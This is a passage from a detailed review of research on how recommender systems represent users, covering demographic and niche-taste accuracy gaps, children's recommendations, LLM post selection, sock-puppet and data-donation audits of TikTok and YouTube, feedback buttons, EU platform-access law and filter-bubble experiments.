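| Recommender | Stereotyped users before | Stereotype score, before and after | Miscalibration, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserKNN | 93.5% | 0.471, 0.467 | 2.79, 2.81 |
| ItemKNN | 74.5% | 0.215, 0.237 | 3.87, 3.86 |
| BPR | 66.4% | 0.164, 0.160 | 4.69, 4.82 |
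| WRMF | 55.9% | 0.071, 0.102 | 4.79, 4.76 |
| NeuMF | 44.2% | 0.116, 0.062 | 4.42, 5.37 |

Before oversampling, UserKNN (which recommends what similar users liked) had the most stereotyping but the least miscalibration. A feed can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Oversampling had mixed results, although the paper's abstract describes it as effective in reducing stereotypes and improving recommendations. Stereotyping fell for three recommenders and rose for two, and whenever it fell, miscalibration rose. Accuracy improved by about 5% for UserKNN and by less than 1% for three others, but fell by nearly 10% for NeuMF, a neural network. These are the best results from a range of oversampling rates. Oversampling repeats a person's ratings, which gives them more weight but adds no new information about what that person likes.

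### Age, gender and country

Researchers compared groups on accuracy before anyone measured stereotyping this way. *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, 2018) found differences in accuracy between demographic groups in two datasets from different domains. The differences sometimes followed group size, but not always, so a small group doesn't necessarily get worse recommendations.

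*Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021) reproduced and extended that work. It found that recommendations were less accurate for women than for men and became steadily less accurate with age. They were more accurate for people from countries with more users in the data. However, how much someone had used the service and how popular their choices were predicted accuracy better than demographics did. Both also varied between demographic groups, so it is hard to say what a gender gap in accuracy reflects.

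Another difficulty with asking people to rate their recommendations is that some groups may give higher ratings than others for the same quality. If women tend to give four stars where men give three, a survey could find that the system serves women better even if everyone received equally good recommendations. *User Bias in Beyond-Accuracy Measurement of Recommendation Algorithms* (2021) checks for this in a survey of more than 11,000 people on a commercial platform, who rated recommendations for qualities such as relevance and novelty. It also compares the ratings by gender, age, personality and curiosity.

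### Do niche tastes get worse feeds?

In film data, even the people who most like popular films have rated many less popular ones. *Multi-sided Exposure Bias in Recommendation* (2020) finds that two common methods, based on similar users and similar items, recommend a much narrower range of films than people have rated. The mismatch is worst for viewers with niche tastes. These viewers have rated more films than others, so a shortage of data doesn't explain it.

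*Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that two methods made larger errors in predicting the music preferences of Last.fm users with tastes outside the mainstream. In a related study, every personalised recommender except SLIM intensified popularity bias for women.

These results depend heavily on how researchers run the test. In the doctoral thesis *Bias in book recommendation*, Daniil (2026) reproduced three prominent studies of popularity bias, on films, music and books, to find out why their results differed. The data, the algorithms and the way users were grouped all contributed, but the evaluation strategy mattered particularly.

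The evaluation strategy can determine whether a study finds popularity bias in a recommender. Suppose a woman watches only obscure films. In one test, the recommender can choose any film she hasn't rated, and it fills her list with hits, which shows the bias. In another, it only ranks films that the researchers have held back from her own history. Those are all obscure, so her list will be too, and the test will miss the bias however strongly the algorithm favours hits.

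In experiments on synthetic and real data, Daniil found that both the presence and the size of popularity bias depended heavily on the data and the algorithm's settings. This fits Schirmer and colleagues' finding that recommendations on film and beer data were, on average, slightly less popular than the items in users' histories. Users with niche tastes get worse recommendations in some well-documented cases, but the evidence doesn't show that this is true in general.

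It is also unclear whether remedies would help niche users for long. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach simulated eight recommenders on four datasets, retraining them as simulated users made new choices. Two re-ranking methods that counteract popularity bias had lasting benefits when suitably configured. But the simulated users picked at random from their top 30 recommendations and nearly always rated the item highly, so a user with niche tastes was as likely to pick a recommended hit as any other item on the list, and about as likely to enjoy it. The simulation can therefore show that less popular items stay visible, but not that the people who like them become happier.

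### Children in systems built for adults

Children are a small minority in most of the available data. Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2025) studied films, music and books in *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains*. Children contributed just under 3% of the film ratings and book interactions and about 11% of the music listening. They found that standard recommenders worked well for children in music, where children preferred popular items, but failed to capture their preferences in films and books. A group's small size seems to matter less when its members share the majority's tastes.

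Even accurate recommendations can be unsuitable for a child. In *When Preference Is Not Enough*, Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2026) used age ratings to examine recommendations on MovieLens and on MyAnimeList, a site where people log the anime they have watched. The recommendations were only modestly less accurate for children than for the best-served users. But between 42% and 45% of the films recommended to children on MovieLens were rated R (for ages 17 and over) or higher, compared with 38% of the films in the children's own histories. On MyAnimeList, 11 of the 25 recommendations for a typical 16-year-old were too mature for that age.

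Some of this reflects what children watch and what the catalogue contains (R-rated films make up 43% of MovieLens). But the researchers also identified 174 children on MyAnimeList who had never watched anything rated R or higher. With UserKNN, all of them got at least one such recommendation, and R-rated titles made up 26% of their lists on average, compared with 13% of the catalogue. A recommender that learns from similar users can attribute those users' interests to a child who doesn't share them.

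Recommender systems can also under-represent a user's language. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, used artificial accounts that behaved like children or adults. YouTube recommended fewer Kyrgyz videos to "child" accounts that had watched Kyrgyz videos than to new accounts. By contrast, accounts that had watched Russian children's videos got mostly Russian recommendations throughout the test. One possible explanation is that YouTube recognised the accounts as children's and had few Kyrgyz videos for children. Sharing a device with an adult who watched Kyrgyz videos increased the number of Kyrgyz recommendations.

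### When traits combine

Intersectional analysis examines people who share a combination of traits, because comparing one trait at a time can hide a problem. Suppose recommendations are right 40% of the time for young women and older men, and 60% of the time for older women and young men. If the four groups are equally large, accuracy is 50% for women, men, young people and older people, so checking gender and age separately would not reveal the difference.

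But the number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. *Gender In Gender Out* (Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson, 2022) used MovieLens data with two genders, seven age groups, 21 occupations and 52 states or territories. That makes 15,288 possible combinations for 5,755 users. Gender, age and occupation alone make 294, or about 20 users each if people were spread evenly, which they aren't. The researchers added one attribute at a time and did not test combinations.

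Twenty people are too few to measure most differences reliably. A group of 20 has a margin of error five times as wide as a group of 500. Detecting a difference between the gender gaps of older and younger users takes about four times as many people as detecting a gender gap of the same size, even if all four groups are equally large. And if researchers tested all 294 combinations at the usual 5% threshold, they would expect about 15 false alarms even if the system were fair.

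In practice, small groups disappear from the results. The 2026 study by Ungruh and colleagues could not examine MovieLens children who had never watched R-rated films, because there were only 12. Researchers can merge small groups, but then older Black women might be counted with all older women, which would hide any problem specific to them. Researchers can also use statistical models that draw on data from larger groups to estimate results for small ones. These models give steadier estimates by pulling unusual groups towards the average, so they are most likely to understate the problem for the groups that differ most.

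Collecting more data would help, but the information is sensitive and many people would rather not give it to a platform. Ahn and Lin's data had only two genders, and they did not analyse combinations of traits. Interviews can show how a feed fails someone with a rare combination of traits, but not how often this happens.

### Whose posts does a language model choose?

Authors can also be represented unequally. *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (2018) separately measures whether women's books are recommended overall and whether each reader's balance of male and female authors carries over, because recommenders don't always reproduce the patterns in their data. Daniil found that popularity bias in one book dataset led to too many recommendations of American authors, whose work dominated the data. Booklens, which Danish public libraries use to suggest similar books,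 systematically under-represented less popular author nationalities. Changing the settings reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

Language models can introduce an imbalance even when they are given no information about a post's author or popularity. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 posts from Twitter, now X, by 1,000 people who had given their age, gender, race, politics and other characteristics in a survey. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, each picked ten posts from batches of 100. The study varied the instructions, such as asking for informative or controversial posts, and how much information the models received besides the text.

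With the text alone, authors aged 65 and over had a share of the chosen posts 3.5 percentage points higher than their share of the rejected ones, while the share for authors aged 25 to 34 was 2.7 points lower. By the same measure, left-leaning authors' share was 3.8 points higher and right-leaning authors' 2.6 points higher, while centrists' was 4.9 points lower. Black authors' share was between 1.6 and 2.7 points lower, depending on the model. Claude and Gemini favoured men, while GPT-4o mini slightly favoured women.

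This is partly because the models favoured longer, more negative and more opinionated posts, especially about news and social issues. These topics made up 49% of posts by people aged 65 and over but 15% of posts by people aged 18 to 24, so favouring them benefits older people.

Pagan and colleagues then adjusted for topic, length, sentiment and other features of the text. Of the 78 group differences that were statistically significant before the adjustment, 25 were no longer significant and three reversed direction. The median reduction was 32.8%. With Claude, men's advantage in the odds of selection fell from about 11% to 4%. The under-representation of Black authors remained significant only with Claude.

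The differences that remain could come from aspects of writing that the researchers did not measure, such as dialect or humour, so they don't prove that the models recognised and favoured certain groups. The adjustment also doesn't make the original gap harmless, because a young author still gets less attention even if the reason is that young people write less about politics.

The results for small groups are especially uncertain. Asian authors were over-represented with all three models, and the difference barely shrank after the adjustment, but the data included only 17 Asian authors. Each model ranked the same posts many times under different instructions. This repetition gives a more precise estimate of how the models rank those 17 people's posts, but it doesn't increase the number of Asian authors in the sample.

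Giving the models data on likes, reposts and follower counts generally widened the gaps, though older authors lost some of their advantage. Also adding authors' demographic details changed little. Instructions mattered more. Asking for controversial posts gave men an 11.5-point advantage, while asking for popular or engaging ones gave them almost none.

The models were not choosing for any particular reader, so the experiment did not measure how well they represent a reader's interests. A personalised feed could correct some of these imbalances or make them worse.

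### Group membership, less data or rarer taste?

A recommender can be less accurate for women than for men just because more of the women have rare tastes. Suppose it predicts correctly 40% of the time for people with common tastes and 20% for people with rare ones, whatever their gender. If 80% of men and 50% of women have common tastes, accuracy will be 36% for men and 30% for women. The six-point gap disappears when researchers compare men and women with equally common tastes.

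Much of the evidence links poor representation to unusual tastes. The popularity of people's choices predicted accuracy better than their demographics did, and viewers with niche tastes got poorly matched lists even though they had rated more films than others. The amount of data about a person also matters, and many studies underestimate its effect because they exclude the people with the least data. Ahn and Lin, for example, excluded everyone with fewer than 20 positive ratings, so their results don't cover newcomers or occasional users.

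Telling a recommender which group someone belongs to doesn't reliably help. When Slokom and colleagues added gender to the training data, accuracy rose by 17% on a small MovieLens dataset but fell slightly on a larger one, where the number of different films recommended across all users also fell, from 1,988 to 1,703. Even when the training data had no gender field, a simple classifier could guess gender from a person's recommendations somewhat better than a baseline that always guessed the majority gender.

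Taste and group membership are hard to separate, because whether a taste is rare depends on who else uses the service. On MovieLens, recommendations were most accurate for people aged 25 to 34. On MyAnimeList, which has a much younger audience, they were most accurate for those aged 15 to 17. Adjusting for popularity can therefore hide the effect of belonging to a minority. Recommendations may also make a taste rarer over time. *Who Gets Heard?* (2025) argues that they reinforce listeners' exposure to familiar music and narrow their preferences, although it does not measure how often this happens.

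An experiment could separate these causes by keeping people's histories fixed and changing who else is in the training data. The 2025 study by Ungruh and colleagues comes close, because it compares recommenders trained on everyone's data with recommenders trained only on children's. Most of the recommenders needed the adults' data to make suitable recommendations for children, so the majority's data does not simply make recommendations worse for the minority. But removing the adults also removes most of the data. A fairer test would replace them with an equal number of additional children, but MovieLens has only 222 children.

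## How can outsiders test a feed without seeing the user model?

Outsiders can compare what goes into a recommender with what comes out. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run artificial accounts with scripted behaviour and record their feeds. In data donation, real users give researchers their own platform records. Outsiders cannot retrain the recommender on different data, as the company behind it can. Companies also routinely run controlled experiments on their users but, as Pappalardo and colleagues note, restrict outsiders' access to the results.

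### Building an artificial viewer

Researchers first choose a trait that an account can act out, such as an interest in bees. An account can't belong to a religion or have had a childhood, so it can only do what the researchers think such a person would do. They therefore need to know the people concerned. *Empire Amplifier* studied language in Kyrgyzstan because parents there feared that YouTube was steering their children towards Russian. When the researchers repeated the audit in Algeria, YouTube mostly recommended recitations of the Quran rather than videos in French. The researchers couldn't interpret this result without knowing what worried Algerians.

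The account then needs a viewing history. A common method is to search for the topic and watch 25 of the results. The account then scrolls through its feed, watching videos that match the interest and skipping the rest. A language model usually decides which videos match, because there are too many to label by hand. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) encountered more than 80,000 videos and gave GPT-4.1 each one's audio transcript, title and description. The model identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time on a hand-labelled test set.

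Language models can also choose how a test account reacts, but they may not follow their instructions. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), a model reads a tweet and decides whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The instructions require at least one active response in every five tweets, but the model judges each tweet with no memory of the previous ones, so it can't track whether it has met this requirement. Researchers should therefore report what their accounts did as well as the instructions they gave the model.

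Feeds also vary with the news, the country and chance. To separate these from personalisation, researchers run a control account at the same time and from the same place, with only the chosen trait changed. Keeping the place constant can be difficult. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, found that some of the servers they used to simulate a location weren't in the advertised country. To measure the effect of chance, they also ran two identically behaving accounts at the same time. The hashtags on one account's videos were on average 10% similar to those on the other's, compared with about 20% for videos within a single feed. Researchers therefore need to know how much identical accounts differ before they can attribute a difference between two feeds to the chosen trait.

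Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, found a way to give several TikTok accounts the same watch history. TikTok's app reports what a person watches to the company's servers. The researchers recorded these reports from an account that watched cooking videos, then sent them again on behalf of four new accounts that hadn't watched anything. TikTok showed all five accounts similar amounts of cooking, and much more than it showed accounts with no history. Researchers can then treat each account differently and see how the feeds diverge. The team also found a way to read the next 200 videos in a feed without watching or skipping any, since either would change what comes next.

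Audits like these can show that a behaviour changes a feed, but not how many real people have feeds that leave out one of their interests. They also can't distinguish a profile gap from a delivery gap, although a supply gap is unlikely if a search returns plenty of recent videos on the missing interest.

### Twin accounts and a 10% interest

Suppose a researcher opens two accounts on the same day, with the same age, location and settings. On each account, the researcher watches 100 videos found through search. Ninety are about football, and the other ten are about beekeeping on one account and pottery on the other. The researcher then reads both feeds without interacting with them.

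The pottery account shows how much beekeeping content a football fan gets without expressing interest in it. If beekeeping makes up 1% of both that account's feed and the beekeeping account's feed, there is no sign that the system has responded to the interest in beekeeping.

Beekeeping can have a larger share of a feed and still be under-represented. Suppose a viewer's interests are 90% football and 10% beekeeping. Some of any feed is unrelated to the viewer's interests, so a proportional feed would be less than 10% beekeeping. If a third of the feed is unrelated, a proportional feed is 60% football and 6.7% beekeeping. Beekeeping is under-represented if it makes up less than a tenth of the videos that match either interest, which in this example means less than 6.7% of the whole feed.

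The number of videos needed depends on the size of the shortfall. These figures give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold:

| Beekeeping's real share of matching videos | Matching videos needed | Videos to collect if a third are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | about 1,670 | about 2,500 |
| 5% | about 240 | about 360 |
| 2% | about 80 | about 120 |

To show that the system has responded to beekeeping at all, testers need a comparison with the pottery account. This requires about 180 videos from each account if beekeeping gets its proportional share, but about 610 if it gets half that. Testers who collect 200 videos per account could therefore easily miss a weak response and conclude that there was none.

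Labelling errors can produce a false shortfall. In Kaplan and colleagues' check against human labels, ChatGPT missed 21% of the cooking videos. If a model missed 21% of beekeeping videos but found every football video, a proportional feed would appear to give beekeeping 8% of the matching videos instead of 10%. Collecting more videos would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer. A better check is to run the model on the 100 videos the account watched and see whether it finds all ten about bees.

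### What happens to the second interest?

These sample sizes assume that two accounts with the same history get similar feeds, which may not be true on TikTok. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran 42 accounts in the summer of 2024, most for about a week and about 3,000 videos each. They gave a third of the accounts an interest in gaming, a third an interest in food, and a third both. Whenever a video matched an account's interests, the account liked it, watched it again and followed its creator.

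TikTok picked up single interests quickly. Gaming videos became markedly more common after an average of 66 videos, and food videos after 140. Gaming eventually made up about 67% of the gaming accounts' feeds, and food about 52% of the food accounts'. Accounts that treated both interests alike got about 49% gaming and 18% food once their feeds had settled.

Accounts varied widely around these averages. Two of the accounts with both interests started on the same day in July. One got 79% gaming and 1% food, while the other got 81% food and less than 1% gaming. Each account's feed had no more of the under-represented interest than the feeds of some accounts that had never shown that interest.

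Early luck, amplified by the feedback loop, could explain the spread between accounts. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and they had no neutral accounts for comparison because TikTok removed them. With such a spread, even a precise figure from thousands of one account's videos is a poor guide to other accounts, so the twin experiment needs several pairs. If accounts were as likely to get too much beekeeping as too little, the chance that all six would get too little is 1 in 64.

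Pecher and colleagues set up 32 accounts with equal interest in cooking and one other topic: the flat-earth theory, vaccines, climate change or US politics. Videos matching either interest soon filled about 70% of the feeds, but nearly all of them were about cooking. Of the other topics, only US politics kept a small share. After three days, the accounts watched another 25 videos on their second topic, but this hardly changed their feeds.

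Another 32 accounts started with only the contested topic but still watched cooking videos when they came up. Over 15 days, the eight accounts for US politics saw a total of 5,117 videos on that topic. The totals for the other groups of eight were 735 videos about a flat earth, 126 about vaccines and six about climate change. By the end, cooking videos dominated the feeds of every group except the one for politics.

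TikTok shows many cooking videos even to users who haven't shown an interest in cooking. In Kaplan and colleagues' audit, an account that skipped everything got 17 cooking videos out of 200, but only three about fitness. An account that likes cooking therefore gets many more chances to confirm that interest than one that likes fitness. Popularity may not be the whole explanation, since Pecher and colleagues found that hashtags about vaccines and US politics had similar numbers of uses. TikTok may also hold back videos on subjects that attract misinformation, but it has no obvious reason to do this with a hobby like beekeeping. The experiment shows that a second interest can nearly disappear from a feed, though this might happen less with ordinary hobbies.

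### Borrowing real people's records

Data donation relies on the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, which entitles people to a copy of the data a platform holds on them. TikTok's copy includes the videos a person watched, liked and searched for. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) uses such records because people's accounts of what they do online can be unreliable, and data that researchers collect from public pages mostly cover popular content.

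For *Analyzing User Engagement*, 347 people donated records covering 9.2 million views. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) studied 1,000 recommendations for each of 220 donors. They counted a video as personalised if it was linked to something the person had done. For example, a video counted if it shared a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos and the person had liked that earlier video or watched it to the end.

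A little over half of the videos counted as personalised, but unrelated videos can also share a hashtag. To estimate how often that happens, the researchers shuffled everyone's first video among the donors, then everyone's second, and so on. About 20% of the shuffled videos still counted as personalised. Allowing for this, they conclude that TikTok personalised between 30% and 50% of the videos.

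That range describes how much of the feed is personalised, but not how fully the feed represents the user's identity and interests. Half of a woman's feed could be personalised and still reflect only one of her ten interests.

Donated records also mix the user's choices with the system's. The quarter of donors with the most personalised feeds liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% for the quarter with the least personalised feeds. Liking may cause personalisation, but people may also like more videos because their feed already suits them. The definition of personalisation adds to the difference. It counts videos that resemble ones the user liked, so someone who likes more videos will have more that count.

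The same problem affects missing interests. If the football follower's records contained no recent poems, but went back far enough, her watch times could show whether she had begun skipping poems before they disappeared from her feed. The records still could not reveal interests that had never appeared in her activity.

### Repeating an audit three years later

Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months trying to reproduce earlier audits of TikTok. One team had published incomplete code, and another team's link didn't work. One audit had used videos about a sporting event that was long over. TikTok had added so many advertisements that they made up about a quarter of what the accounts saw. It also banned five of the new accounts near the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards.

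About 36% of the videos matched the interests that the researchers had given their accounts, which is still within the range that Vombatkere and colleagues found. Earlier audits had found that following a creator affected the feed most, but this time watching a video did.

The artificial accounts' likes and follows may have had no effect, which would be a simpler explanation than a change to TikTok's algorithm. When the researchers requested the accounts' data, most of the likes and follows were missing. The same happened with ordinary accounts used only through the website, while likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected. Baumann and colleagues and Pecher and colleagues also ran their accounts in a web browser, so their likes may not have counted either, although watching videos still would have.

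The choice of measure also affects whether location appears to have a large or a moderate effect on feeds, even when the videos are the same. With a strict measure of shared hashtags, feeds from different countries were usually about a tenth as similar to one another as feeds within the United States. With a looser measure that required only one matching hashtag, similarity was about 65% between countries and 80–90% within the United States.

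### Do the feedback buttons work?

Platforms usually offer buttons for correcting a feed that misrepresents someone. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) tested YouTube's buttons with 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to each video. The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to groups, and the button sent YouTube a different signal for each group. They then checked how often YouTube recommended similar videos.

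YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" option prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12%, and "Not interested" 11%. YouTube objected that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", according to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*.

By contrast, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) found that "Not interested" cut an unwanted topic's share of the homepage by 88% on average, more than any other method tested. The study used artificial accounts in August 2022. Each watched 40 videos on a political or anti-religious topic, then tried 40 times to get rid of the topic using one method. None of the methods significantly changed the recommendations beside a video.

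Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube as usual and may have watched more videos like the ones they had rejected, while the artificial accounts did nothing but reject the topic. "Not interested" can therefore nearly clear a topic from the homepage if someone uses it persistently, but Mozilla's figures are probably closer to what most people experience. The artificial accounts' results are also less precise, because each figure for a topic and method comes from just 50 recommendations. In a survey by Liu, Wu and Resnick, 44% of American adults who use YouTube didn't know that the "Not interested" button existed.

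Kaplan and colleagues ran a newer test on TikTok's mobile app. They copied an account that had watched cooking videos, then had the copies react to cooking in three ways. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it, and 4.75% for those that pressed "Not interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from that of an account with no history. In ten of 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button worked significantly better than skipping.

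The researchers then had some accounts start watching the topic again. It returned strongly in 11 of the 15 runs after skipping, and in five of the 15 after pressing the button. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, which fits the case of a gambler who wants to stop seeing betting videos. The same effect helps someone who wants a lost interest back, provided that the feed still shows an occasional video on that topic.

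Unlike Instagram's editable list of interests, these buttons only let users reject videos. Farah could press "Not interested" on videos for conservative Muslim women, but that wouldn't tell the system that she wants progressive ones. If the system treats both as one topic, she might lose the few progressive videos she gets. None of the three tests measured whether rejecting one kind of video also removes similar videos that the user wants.

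### What EU law opens up

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users and researchers some rights that don't depend on a platform's voluntary cooperation. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommenders use and any options for changing them. These explanations tell users how the system works in general, but the article doesn't entitle them to see their own user model.

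Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. This is a poor remedy for someone whose minor interest, such as beekeeping, has disappeared from their feed, because a feed that isn't based on the person won't select videos for that interest either. But it could help researchers, because a volunteer could compare the two versions on the same day and in the same place. That would provide something like the neutral baseline that Baumann and colleagues lacked. The comparison would be imperfect if the versions also differed in other ways, such as how much they favour popular videos.

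Article 40, paragraph 12 gives researchers who meet certain conditions access to these large platforms' public data to study "systemic risks" in the EU. Mosnar and colleagues say that this permits them to break TikTok's rules against automated accounts, as do Pecher and colleagues. That is an interpretation, because the paragraph doesn't mention such accounts. Pecher and colleagues also ran their audit through servers in the United States, although the paragraph concerns risks in the EU.

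Public data show what people post, but not what each person's feed contains. To study feeds, researchers can apply under paragraph 4 to a national regulator, which can require a platform to provide internal data. The European Commission's detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025. They list examples of data researchers can request, including records of what individuals saw and the data used to personalise recommendations. Applicants must show that the data will help them study a systemic risk, such as a threat to fundamental rights. This is easier to argue for a religious or linguistic minority than for people who share a niche interest, such as beekeeping. Platforms can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets.

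Even access to public data has been disputed, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing it. Audits published in 2026 still used artificial accounts, but researchers had planned at least some of these audits before the new route opened. Pecher and colleagues, for example, ran most of their accounts in September 2025. If researchers obtain the internal data, they could check whether an interest missing from someone's feed is also missing from the user model, which they can't establish with artificial accounts or donated viewing records.

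## Do personalised feeds narrow what people see?

Many of the artificial accounts on TikTok ended up with feeds dominated by cooking, even when researchers had given them a second interest. People have argued since 2011 about whether personalisation also narrows real users' feeds. That year, the internet activist Eli Pariser published *The Filter Bubble*, in which he warned that software was quietly editing what each person sees and cutting people off from opposing opinions and new subjects. To illustrate this, he asked friends to search Google for "Egypt" during the revolution there. One friend's first page of results prominently featured the revolution, while another's didn't link to it at all. The journalist Jacob Weisberg soon tried something similar with five people of differing politics and found only minor differences.

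Pariser's claim has several parts, and some can be true without the others. The basic one is that a personalised feed is narrower than what the person would otherwise have seen, such as friends' posts in date order or a list of bestsellers. He also claimed that the feed gets narrower over time as the system learns. He blamed this narrowing on the software rather than the person's own choices, and expected it to change people's beliefs. But a feed can narrow over the years because its user has settled into a few favourite subjects, and it can change someone's opinions without narrowing.

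"Narrow" has two meanings. In studies of politics, a narrow feed shows little from the other side. A feed can also cover a narrow range of subjects, which is what matters to a beekeeper whose feed is balanced between left and right but has no videos about bees. Pappalardo and colleagues' survey defines a filter bubble differently, as content that conforms to a person's own preferences or beliefs, so a feed that represented someone perfectly would count as a bubble.

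### Politics on Facebook and YouTube

In an early study of Facebook, Bakshy and colleagues (2015) found that the site's algorithm and its users' own choices both made political content there more one-sided, according to *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026). *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes similar later findings that like-minded sources supply a significant share of what people see on Facebook, and that personalisation accounts for part of this, but not most of it.

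Evidence from YouTube seemed to conflict. Test accounts that blindly followed recommendations got politically biased videos, but records of real viewers showed no increase over time in the radical content they watched. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) argue in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that neither method can show what the same person would have watched without recommendations, which might have been even more biased than the feed.

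The researchers selected 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans. Thirty-two were almost entirely centrist, and 93 contained varying amounts of far-right content. For each history, four artificial accounts watched the same 60 videos as the real person. One account then continued with the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always played the top video in the sidebar, another picked at random from the sidebar, and the third picked at random from the homepage.

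On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the users whose histories they had copied. The difference was small for centrists and larger for users with more far-right content in their histories. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, its recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect.

That conclusion has limits. The experiment included no left-wing viewers. A person's actual viewing is also an imperfect stand-in for viewing without recommendations, because YouTube had presumably recommended some of those videos. A person's history explained only 3% to 7% of the variation in the gap between actual and recommended viewing, so recommendations could have made some people's viewing more partisan even though the average effect was moderating.

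In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching moderate news. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos of the switch, whether the account had watched 30 or 120 videos before it. They remained on the homepage for longer, especially when the account had a longer history.

### Building a bubble on purpose

Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube to test how more one-sided recommendations affect beliefs. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. In the first three, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four real YouTube recommendations, up to four times. Three of the four options took the same side as the video just watched for half the participants, and two did for the other half. The researchers surveyed everyone about a week beforehand and again straight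 afterwards.

The one-sided menus raised the share of liberal videos in liberals' choices by six percentage points and lowered it in conservatives' choices by 12, but they hardly changed people's opinions. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. Only two groups shifted significantly, both in the third experiment and both towards the conservative end: conservatives by 0.03, and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

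The bubble was quite weak, however, because each menu favoured the side of the last video, so a single choice from the other side reversed the next menu. A system that uses months of viewing history wouldn't reverse so easily. Someone choosing at random would pick the starting side 75% of the time at first, then 62.5%, 56% and 53%, an average of 62%, compared with 50% for balanced menus.

The fourth experiment tested the related idea of a "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. People watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and the two versions had indistinguishable effects on their opinions. Liu and colleagues also analysed YouTube's actual recommendations on their topics and found that the videos recommended after extreme ones were slightly more moderate.

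The average viewing session in the first three experiments was 23 minutes. This is long for a persuasion experiment but very short compared with years of using YouTube, and the researchers say they can't rule out effects of long exposure or on a small, susceptible group. The recommendations came from YouTube's public interface and weren't based on anyone's viewing history. The experiments therefore tested whether one-sided recommendations change opinions quickly, but did not test whether personalisation produces them.

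### Switching the algorithm off, and on

Field experiments can last longer because people keep using their own accounts. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace some users' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. Those users engaged less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

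Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching off a feed algorithm might not undo its earlier effects. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three-quarters had used the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the experiment could test the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

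Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, as on Facebook and Instagram, but switching it on did. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party allegiance and feelings about the two parties didn't measurably change.

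Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each version of their feed.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Posts by political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts by news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts by entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative share of political posts seen by Democrats | 5.4% | 9.3% |
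| Conservative share of political posts seen by Republicans and independents | 52.4% | 54.2% |

The accounts Democrats had chosen to follow gave them very little conservative content, and the algorithm added some, which is the opposite of a political bubble. Democrats' views barely changed in the experiment, but Republicans' and independents' did, which suggests that a feed can persuade people without hiding the other side. In a separate experiment on X, moving hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down the feed affected how people felt about the opposing party, so the kind of political post people see can matter as well as the balance between left and right.

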